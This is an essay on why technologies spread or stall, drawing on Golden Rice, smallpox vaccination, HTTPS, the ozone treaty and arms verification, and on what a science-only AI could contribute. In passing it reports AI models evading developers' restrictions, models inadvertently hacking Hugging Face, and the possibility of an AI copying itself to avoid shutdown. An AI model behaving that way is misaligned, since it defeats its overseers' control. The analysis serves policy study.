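Golden Rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds several hundred thousand children a year, and many of them die. According to a Philippine Court of Appeals ruling, the rice was meant to supply part of people's daily vitamin A requirement and complement other programmes.

Golden Rice's inventors described the first version in 2000, but it contained too little beta-carotene. Researchers announced a version with much more in 2005, and later had to replace the strain they were testing because it yielded less than local varieties. Researchers therefore spent much of the first 15 years improving the rice.

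Opponents were also active. In 2013, more than 400 people uprooted a field trial in the Philippines, by the count of GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers and celebrated the action. Food-safety agencies in Australia, Canada and the United States later raised no safety concerns, and the Philippines permitted commercial growing in July 2021. Then the dispute moved to the courts:

- In April 2023, the Supreme Court issued a writ in favour of opponents who wanted to stop the commercial release, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Farmers in the Philippines blocked from commercially releasing GMO Golden Rice* (2023).
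- In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, as the rice's developer, the Philippine Rice Research Institute or PhilRice, announced.
- After the court modified its decision that August, PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.
- In December 2025, the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, according to a US government report described by Manila Bulletin (2025).

MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, was the lead opponent in court. It has since criticised another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, which regulators approved in April 2026 (ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026)). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports its objections that regulators assess risks poorly, that farmers could end up in debt to companies that own the seed, and that malnutrition comes from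 poverty. Making the grain more nutritious would not resolve any of these objections. Some are claims about safety that more testing could help settle, but others concern who should control farming.

Consumers may be easier to win over than farmers. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults. Reliable information and confidence that they could buy the rice had the strongest links with wanting to eat it. Farmers have less reason to want the rice, because they would earn no more from growing it unless buyers paid extra.

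### What the Bass model says about persuasion

Marketing researchers have a simple way to separate outside persuasion from the effect of earlier users. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven household products. The number of new adopters per year is

(p + qN/M)(M − N).

Here M is the number of people who will eventually adopt, and N is the number who already have, so M − N people remain. Each remaining person's yearly tendency to adopt has two parts. The first, p, represents influences that don't depend on other users, such as advertising or a government campaign. The second, qN/M, represents imitation and grows as more people adopt.

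Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of models like this. Typical values are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. If q is larger than p, new adoption peaks after

ln(q/p) / (p + q)

years, which is 6.2 years for the typical values. Changing p and q separately has different effects:

| p | q | Years until new adoption peaks | Years until 90% have adopted |
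|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.003 | 0.38 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| 0.03 | 0 | Peaks at the start | 76.8 |

Doubling either p or q brings the peak forward by about two years, but doubling q speeds up later adopters much more. Without imitation, a campaign would have to win over every user separately and would take 77 years to reach 90%. But if p is zero, nobody ever starts, however high q is. Visible success can therefore replace most outside persuasion, but some is still needed to start adoption. In Sutch's account of hybrid corn, the government campaign raised p and the drought raised q.

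Imitation also includes a lot of persuasion. Even when a technology seems to sell itself, its users are often recommending it to friends and answering their questions. An AI without models of humans could benefit from this persuasion without taking part in it.

The model cannot predict whether a technology will succeed, because it assumes that all M people eventually adopt. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, warn that forecasts based on it are too optimistic, because the data come mostly from successful products. If a court bans a product, M becomes zero, and neither advertising nor imitation can spread it. Delays before launch may also predict slower adoption. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household products that took longer to get from development to market had a lower p and a later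 peak.

### When a technology can sell itself

The sociologist Everett Rogers identified five attributes that help an innovation spread. An innovation spreads more easily when people see it as better than what they have, compatible with their habits and beliefs, and simple to use. It also helps if they can try it on a small scale and see the results. Only the first attribute is about how much better the technology is.

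Rogers's attributes mostly concern the person deciding whether to adopt, but Golden Rice also needed a permit and had organised opponents. Combining his list with the examples above suggests that a technology can spread with little persuasion if:

1. the person who pays for it or does the work also gets the benefit;
2. the benefit is quick and easy to see;
3. the first purchase or trial is small;
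4. nobody else has to give permission;
5. no organised group expects to lose from it.

| Technology | Who benefits | When they can tell | Smallest trial | Outside obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | The farmer | At harvest | Part of a field | Few |
| Ether | The patient and the surgeon | At once | One operation | Few |
| Antisepsis | Mostly the patient | After many operations | One operation | Few |
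| Oral rehydration | The child | While the diarrhoea continues | One drink | Few |
| Golden Rice | Children who eat it | Hardly ever | One field | A permit and a lawsuit |

Antisepsis and oral rehydration were cheap to try and needed nobody's permission, but still took decades to spread, which suggests that a benefit people can easily see is especially important. But five well-known cases are not enough to establish how much each condition matters. A large enough advantage may also make up for a missing condition. Mobile networks, for example, needed licences and expensive masts, but demand was so strong that companies paid for both.

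### Protection against catastrophes

Technologies that reduce the risk of a catastrophe usually fail the first two conditions. Suppose a new method makes advanced AI less likely to escape its developers' control, but also makes it slower and more expensive to run. The developer that adopts it bears both disadvantages, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. It is also hard to see that the method works, because success means that no escape happens.

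Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year and the method cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is about 90% without the method and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the method worked, so other developers would see little success to imitate. In the Bass model, q would be low, and most adoption would have to come from outside influence, such as laws, campaigns or pressure from customers. The same problem helps explain why so many schools lack good ventilation, and perhaps why some people refuse vaccines.

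Farmers saw what hybrid corn could do when they had a bad year. AI developers might learn the value of a safety method from a small accident in the same way, but the method needs to be in use before the worst accidents, because those are the ones it is supposed to prevent. Even after an accident, a developer could organise against a rule requiring the method if it expected to lose its lead by adopting it.

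Some safety methods do have a private benefit that customers can see. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers, partly as a step towards safer AI. It spread quickly among chatbot developers after 2022, largely because it made chatbots much more useful. A science-only AI could not use this method on itself, because the method relies on human judgements. But such an AI might look for other safety methods that also make systems cheaper or more reliable, which developers would have a selfish reason to adopt.

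## Can engineering remove the obstacles to adoption?

When a technology doesn't meet the conditions for spreading without persuasion, its designers can sometimes change it until it does. BRAC's scientists did this in Bangladesh when they found a recipe for oral rehydration that needed no spoon. A defender of science-only AI could propose doing the same on a larger scale. People would find out why nobody is using an invention and give the AI the reason as a technical requirement, such as "stable at 40 degrees" or "works with existing equipment". To meet the first requirement, the AI would need to understand how heat affects proteins, but it wouldn't need to understand the nurse whose clinic has no refrigerator.

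### The smallpox vaccine

Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that a mild infection with cowpox protected people from smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, 184 years later. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the eradication campaign, people took up vaccination eagerly from the start because they feared the disease. Yet in 1967, smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people. Many vaccinations had failed, especially in hot countries, and many governments could not keep vaccination campaigns going.

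Liquid smallpox vaccine lost its potency within days without refrigeration. In the late 1940s, the British microbiologist Leslie Collier developed a better way to freeze-dry it, adding a soluble protein that protected the virus. The powder stayed potent for over a month in the tropics. Under WHO's standard for the freeze-dried vaccine, each millilitre must still contain at least 100 million infectious units of virus after four weeks at 37°C. People could give a science-only AI this kind of requirement.

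Laboratories often failed to meet that standard. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter of the official history, describes a 1967 survey of producers. Of the 59 laboratories that replied, only 16 reported that their last three batches had all passed the heat test, and 15 gave no results for it. WHO had to organise independent testing and send experts to help producers. After 1971, every country with a national eradication programme used only freeze-dried vaccine.

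The other technical advance was a needle with two prongs. In the early 1960s, Benjamin Rubin of the American company Wyeth thought of grinding down the eye of a sewing needle to leave a fork that held a droplet of vaccine. The vaccinator dipped the needle and jabbed the skin 15 times. Even people who could not read learned the method easily. In tests, 98 to 100% of first vaccinations succeeded, and each used a quarter as much vaccine as before.

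Wyeth had designed the needle for a single use. WHO developed a version in harder steel that could survive repeated sterilising in a flame, and shortened it to save metal. Each needle cost half a cent. WHO also used jet injectors, which forced vaccine into the skin under high pressure, but these needed skilled staff to repair them. By 1969, the needle had replaced them wherever teams were giving only the smallpox vaccine.

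A rough calculation shows how much reliable vaccination could help. Suppose each case infects five people when nobody is immune, and a campaign reaches 80% of the population. If a fraction t of vaccinations succeed, each case infects

5 × (1 − 0.8t)

people. With t at 50%, each case infects three others and the disease spreads quickly. With t at 98%, each case infects about 1.1.

The new vaccine and needle sharply reduced smallpox even in countries with poorly run programmes. By the end of 1971, only three countries in eastern and southern Africa still had the disease. This is good evidence for the defender, because better tools partly made up for poor organisation.

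### What the better tools left undone

An outbreak in which each case infects 1.1 people still grows, though slowly. To end it, health workers had to find cases (surveillance) and stop them from infecting others (containment). They isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them. From 1974, the programme aimed to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks, begin containment within 48 hours and see no new cases after 17 days.

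These methods were decisive in the crowded parts of South Asia, where tens of thousands of workers searched for cases. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, and India, Nepal and Bangladesh in 1975. Before 1967, officials had mostly counted vaccinations instead of cases. Several countries reported with satisfaction that they had vaccinated at least half their people in a year, although smallpox remained common.

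Soviet and American support allowed the campaign to run worldwide. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated more than 80% of the vaccine the campaign needed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. The history magazine Origins notes that President Johnson expanded American aid for western and central Africa in 1965. American rules barred spending that aid on petrol or vehicle repairs, so WHO paid for them.

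The smallpox eradication campaign was short of money throughout. In 1966, WHO's members approved $2.4 million for its first year by a very narrow margin. The campaign cost about $300 million over 13 years, while smallpox was costing the world over $1.35 billion a year. A better vaccine could hardly have made the investment more attractive. Donors hesitated partly because they had already spent heavily on a malaria eradication campaign that was failing.

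The campaign also depended on local people's cooperation. Staff asked village leaders for support, and *Multifaceted contributions*, a history of the work in India, describes how the programme hired short-term workers from the communities it was trying to reach. Some officials used force instead. Nepali Times cites the historian Paul Greenough's finding that officials in India and Bangladesh sometimes used heavy-handed methods. These methods helped contain outbreaks but may have made people more suspicious of later vaccination campaigns.

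Historians still disagree about who deserves the credit for eradicating smallpox. *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) questions accounts in which a few Americans carried the successful ideas from country to country. Smallpox was also an unusually easy target because its rash was easy to recognise, no animal carried the virus, and vaccination gave long-lasting protection. An equally good campaign could fail against a disease without these features.

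### Changing the default on the web

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and a visitor's browser. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's identity. Until 2015, most owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public that December, made certificates free and automatic. A program on the website's server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the site's address (for example, by placing a file there for Let's Encrypt to check), and renews the certificate before it expires.

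The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted rose from about 40% in late 2015 to 81% in early 2020. By then, Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of human traffic on the internet company Cloudflare's network was encrypted in the summer of 2026. Free certificates were one reason for the growth. Another was that Google's browser Chrome began to label all unencrypted sites "Not secure" in 2018, so owners who did nothing risked frightening their visitors.

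Browser makers and large networks are now replacing part of the encryption itself. Before a browser and a server exchange encrypted messages, they have to agree on a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the usual way of doing this. Nobody has such a computer yet, but spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Post-quantum key exchange is designed to resist this attack. Browsers combine it with the old method, so an attacker would have to break both.

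Post-quantum encryption protected 3% of human traffic to Cloudflare in early 2024 and 71% in late November 2026, according to the Greek news site iGuRu.gr's *Post-quantum encryption 7 στις 10 επισκέψεις στο internet είναι ήδη θωρακισμένες* (2026). Heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the growth to browser updates. Most users probably never noticed the change.

Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the website owner's server over a second connection. In September, only about 15% of those servers supported the new method. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against comparing this share of servers directly with the traffic figure, which is a share of requests. A few busy sites can account for a lot of traffic. Still, the owner or hosting company has to upgrade each server, because a browser update cannot do it.

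Old equipment made even the capable servers harder to switch. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) explains that the new method adds 1,216 bytes to the opening message, compared with 32 for the old one, so the message no longer fits in one packet. About 0.34% of the servers that Cloudflare tested could not handle the larger message, so Cloudflare used to open with the old method and wait for the server to request the new one, which slowed the connection. It now tests servers every day and opens with the new method wherever it works. Among the servers tested so far, 99.2% of post-quantum connections no longer need a second attempt.

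A science-only AI could have designed this solution, because the design depends on what servers do and not on what their owners think. But the solution only helps servers that already support the new method. The next step, replacing the digital signatures that prove a website's identity, needs more coordination between browsers, servers and the organisations that issue certificates. Cloudflare (2026) now plans to complete its own switch by 2027 instead of 2029, because AI has sped up the research that could threaten today's encryption.

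A shared default can also spread a mistake to everyone. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) says that most of the new methods rely on one family of mathematical problems, called lattice problems, and that no alternative works everywhere. Anthropic recently published new attacks on these problems. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy, so they don't threaten the encryption in use. A more serious flaw would affect most of the web at once, although the old method would still protect connections against ordinary computers.

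### An injection twice a year

Daily pills can prevent HIV infection, but many people find it hard to keep taking them. Lenacapavir, another preventive drug, is injected only once every six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 55 of the 3,204 on daily pills. Tests on a sample of the women showed that most of those given pills were not taking them regularly. Replacing daily pills with twice-yearly injections therefore removed an obstacle that years of counselling had not removed.

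The price is a different kind of obstacle. After American regulators approved lenacapavir for prevention in June 2025, Gilead set a list price of $28,218 a year. Two Indian manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions for about $40 a year from 2027. Gilead's licence covers 120 mostly poorer countries but not Brazil, Mexico or Peru, although people there took part in trials. The list price is about 700 times the generic one, so manufacturing can account for very little of it. An AI that halved the manufacturing cost might save $20 a year per person.

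Until the generics arrive, poorer countries depend on donors. In 2025, the US government and the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, planned to supply the injections to up to two million people over three years. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. If those users were added evenly, fewer than 700,000 would start in 2026, while about 1.3 million people a year catch HIV and far more are at risk. Each user also needs an HIV test before every injection and someone to give the injection. The United States cut much of its other health aid in 2025, including money for the clinics and outreach workers that provide these services.

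Gilead is also testing a version that people would need only once a year. That could halve the number of visits, but governments and insurers would still have to decide whom to pay for.

### Where redesign works best

Engineering changed the web fastest where a few organisations could act for everyone else:

| Change | Who has to decide | What is left for others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted websites | Browser makers, hosting companies and site owners | Often nothing |
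| Post-quantum browsers | A few browser makers and networks | Accept an update |
| Post-quantum servers | Each owner or hosting company | Upgrade old software |
| Lenacapavir | Governments, donors and insurers | Pay, run clinics and return every six months |

Browser makers could also change the default without asking anyone for much money, and most users had no reason to object. The smallpox campaigners' needle made vaccination cheaper and easier, but someone still had to pay the vaccinators, and villagers still had to agree to be vaccinated. Where money or consent is missing, a better design often makes one step easier, and the next step becomes the obstacle. Lenacapavir made it easier to stay protected from HIV, so funding and delivery now matter more.

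Some redesigns reduce the need for money or consent. A needle that used only a quarter as much vaccine let each donation reach more people, and a heat-stable vaccine saved the cost of refrigeration. A science-only AI might find many savings like these. They help most when a project is just short of what it needs, and much less when a government doesn't want to pay at all.

### Who writes the requirements?

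The heat standard for smallpox vaccine is a good counterexample to premise 4, the claim that an AI without human models cannot help after the design stage. The standard reflects what WHO's staff knew about remote clinics, bad roads and broken refrigerators, but does not mention them. Nurses, engineers and field workers could pass on much of their knowledge as technical requirements like this one, and the AI could meet them without knowing why they existed.

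The AI would then depend on people's diagnosis, which can be wrong. In the 1967 survey, over 70% of the labelled vaccine containers held at least 100 doses, because large containers were cheaper to fill. Few producers realised that a vaccinator in a small village might use only some of the doses and have to throw the rest away. An AI that had to minimise the cost per dose would have made the same mistake.

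Officials can also misread people's reasons for refusing. Nepali Times describes a historian's finding that people who hesitated over smallpox vaccination were called superstitious, when the programme had not explained the benefits well enough and often vaccinated at times that were difficult for working people. Engineers can't fix superstition, but they might address inconvenient hours with a vaccine that a neighbour could give in the evening. An AI that understood people might have questioned the officials' explanation, whereas a science-only AI would have to accept it.

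A long list of requirements may also reveal a lot about people. "Usable by someone who cannot read" implies that some users cannot read, and thousands of such facts could add up to a crude human model. Developers would have to decide how many to allow. Kumar and Garrabrant saw the same difficulty in describing a transit system.

Fast design would make it easier to recover from a wrong diagnosis of the obstacle. A science-only AI could produce ten versions of a vaccine container or a needle, and field workers could try them and report which ones failed. WHO also learned from field tests, trying needles in Egypt, Kenya and Liberia before choosing one method. But each round takes as long as the field test, and a change to the vaccine itself may need new trials and another approval.

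## Can a technical demonstration replace persuasion?

Clear evidence might change the mind of a government that doesn't want to act, even where a better product may not. A science-only AI could perhaps prove that something is possible or dangerous, and officials could draw their own conclusions without anyone arguing the case. Governments have faced such evidence before, and its effects varied widely.

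### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

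Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. Other propellants were cheap, and many shoppers had already switched. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam, and the industry fought further limits. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1981 because it saw no market for them.

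In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by a third or more since the early 1970s. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

The hole probably contributed to the treaty by alarming the public, but it doesn't explain the treaty by itself. Governments had signed a framework agreement on ozone two months before the British paper came out. Scientists weren't sure that chlorine had caused the hole until they flew instruments through it, and they announced those results two weeks after the signing in Montreal. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on forecasts for the whole planet and left Antarctica out.

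An agreement also served the interests of the United States and its producers. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth over $3 trillion, mostly from fewer cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits to Americans would have been more than $1 trillion. American producers expected stricter rules at home, so they preferred limits that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Poorer countries had less to gain, so negotiators gave them ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

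### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had approved roughly $1 billion for education in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many it had or what the United States should do about them. President Eisenhower tried to calm the public, while Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate Democratic leader, held weeks of hearings on American weakness. Supporters of federal money for schools, whose earlier bills had failed, presented their plans as a matter of defence. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap", but by late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range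 missiles and was well behind.

Sputnik therefore led the US government to act very quickly, but people who already had plans decided what it meant, and some of them were wrong. It also made the United States and the Soviet Union compete harder.

### A bomb on a barren island

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed exploding an atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of many countries. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race.

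Officials had already discussed a demonstration at the end of May. They worried that the bomb might fail, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the area, and that Japan's military leaders would not be impressed. The United States would also have only two bombs ready by early August. On 16 June, four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, said they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

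Nobody can know whether they were right. After the destruction of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan's six-man war council still divided evenly over the terms of surrender, and the emperor had to decide. A demonstration over an empty island would probably have had less effect. But Franck's group also wanted to influence the Soviet Union and world opinion after the war, which the objections about Japan didn't address.

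The United States later held something like the demonstration the Franck Report had proposed. In July 1946, it exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of foreign observers, including two from the Soviet Union, while the United Nations was discussing international control. The talks still failed, because the Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs and the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. This was only a partial test of Franck's idea, since the bombing of Hiroshima had already damaged trust, as he had feared.

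| Demonstration | Who saw it | What they learned | What stood in the way of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Everyone | Ozone was disappearing | The cost of substitutes, which was falling |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Everyone | Soviet rockets could reach orbit | Both countries wanted to be ahead |
| Bikini, 1946 | Invited observers and the press | What the bomb did to ships | Neither side would disarm or accept controls first |

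### What a demonstration changes

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to halt a dangerous kind of research. Each gains 10 if both halt and loses 5 if it halts alone. A government that carries on gets 0. If q is the chance that the other government will halt, halting is worthwhile when

10q − 5(1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/3.

If scientists privately convince each government of the danger, each may still doubt that the other believes it, and q may stay low. A public demonstration can raise q because each government knows that the other has seen it, and knows that the other knows this. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

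Now suppose a government gets 12 if it carries on while the other halts, because it takes the lead in a valuable technology. Each government then does better by carrying on, whether or not the other halts, so both may carry on even if they fully understand the danger. A demonstration can correct a mistake about these numbers, for example by showing an official that a technology is far more dangerous than it seemed, but it can't make a country stop wanting an advantage.

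### Checking on a rival

Verification technology can help with the remaining problem. It lets rivals keep checking whether the others are honoring an agreement, whereas a demonstration gives them a fact about the world. Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating. In the example, a government that cheats gets 12 if nobody notices, and 0 if the other finds out and resumes its own research. If the chance of detection is d, cheating brings 12(1 − d) on average, which is less than the 10 from keeping the agreement if d is more than 1/6.

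Nuclear test bans depended on this kind of technology. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock sliding past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and some ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that small underground tests would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. The United States then wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

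The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal and banning only those in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Better seismology later made a complete ban practical to monitor, but some governments still didn't want one. The network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though the explosion was smaller than one kiloton. The treaty has still not come into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

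Similar proposals exist for AI. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Developers would keep a log of each large training run, and inspectors would take a sample of chips and check that their records matched the logs. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

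1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, so governments would also have to track chips from the factory. Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Engineers would still have to stop owners from tampering with the chips, and more efficient training methods could let a cheater use fewer of them. A science-only AI might be very good at solving these problems, but governments would have to agree to the inspections, and chip makers would have to build the devices.

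### What followed Mythos

The Trump administration began by removing restrictions on AI. But when Anthropic revealed in April 2026 what Mythos Preview could do, senior officials reacted within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, who had championed deregulation, became more concerned after a White House briefing on the model, as TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes. He then told the heads of the main AI companies that they needed to work together.

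Turning this concern into policy was harder. In early May, a White House adviser suggested that new models might have to be proven safe before release, like drugs. The White House retreated from the idea within 48 hours (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*). Officials also fought over who should be in charge, and Bessent complained privately that progress was too slow (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*).

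President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for this. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected in person, and the final order allowed at most 30 so that companies could take part without delaying their releases. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) says that Mythos prompted the administration to speed up AI policy work it had already begun.

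That is good evidence that the model's abilities affected the timing, but weaker evidence that they affected the content, which reflected months of lobbying and worries about competition with China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives other reasons for the change of direction, including AI models that had evaded their developers' restrictions and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI.

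### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. That summer, AI models had caused several security breaches. In July, for example, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs.

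*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to these failures. That reading is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the failures mattered compared with, say, the companies' wish to avoid stricter laws. Even if the failures did cause the accord, it leaves companies mostly to police themselves and doesn't bind foreign developers. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

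### A private warning about encryption

The strongest case for demonstrations comes from cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that no real system used yet. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They needed little persuading because other experts could run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see it succeed.

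AI companies disclosed more serious findings in private. From the summer onwards, at least three told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this alarmed the agency, and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal it.

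VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused, but the Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all did. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such research and a first look at important findings.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other government bodies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption. VandeHei attributes the warning directly to the companies' disclosures. Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the new American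 standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They have restricted access to the findings, but they don't mention a pause in their statement, and they endorse the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The discoveries therefore seem to have changed the behaviour of a government and several companies within months. But the case was unusually favourable, because the NSA employs many people who can judge a mathematical result for themselves, and protecting American secrets is its job. A pause in one kind of research also hurts an AI company much less than a delay to its main product. When the government considered delaying products in May, the industry resisted and mostly won.

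The public received a conclusion without the evidence for it, and many people misunderstood. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to explain that there was no sign AI had broken modern encryption. At first it was unclear which discoveries the government meant, because Anthropic had just published unrelated work on the lattice problems behind the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

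### Experiments on evidence and opinion

A few experiments have measured how people respond to information about AI or to research findings in general. None of the experiments below used a live demonstration, so they are indirect evidence.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and others only described the think tank. Even on such a technical subject, the stories worked about as well as the expert information. Legislators who got either one clicked on links about 30% more often than those who got only the description. Clicks show interest, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's opinion or vote changed.

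Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People still cared more about the immediate harms.

A study in Brazil gives stronger evidence that information can change what officials do. Jonas Hjort and his colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made those mayors' towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters are cheap and bring in money, so the mayors had good reason to use the information.

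People who have already thought hard about a risk may be harder to persuade. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 forecasters and AI experts, half of them worried and half sceptical, to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected learning the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. They said this before the incidents of 2026, and people are not always good at predicting what will change their minds.

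### What a science-only AI could show

Most of the technical work in these cases required no understanding of people. A science-only AI could have predicted the damage to the ozone layer and looked for replacements for CFCs. It might also find weaknesses in encryption, since these are mathematical, and help design the instruments for checking an arms agreement.

It could even help to prove that a discovery is real without giving it away. If a laboratory says it can break a certain kind of encryption, a sceptical official can choose a key and ask it to recover the secret. Success shows that the attack works but doesn't reveal the method. This wouldn't have settled the matter in December, because the companies had not yet broken anything and a full attack might have needed enormous computing power.

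A science-only AI would be a poor source of evidence about some of the dangers that most concern governments. To show officials that an AI might deceive its users or manipulate voters, researchers need an AI that models people. They could study general-purpose models, but then they would have to build and contain the kind of system the science-only approach is meant to avoid.

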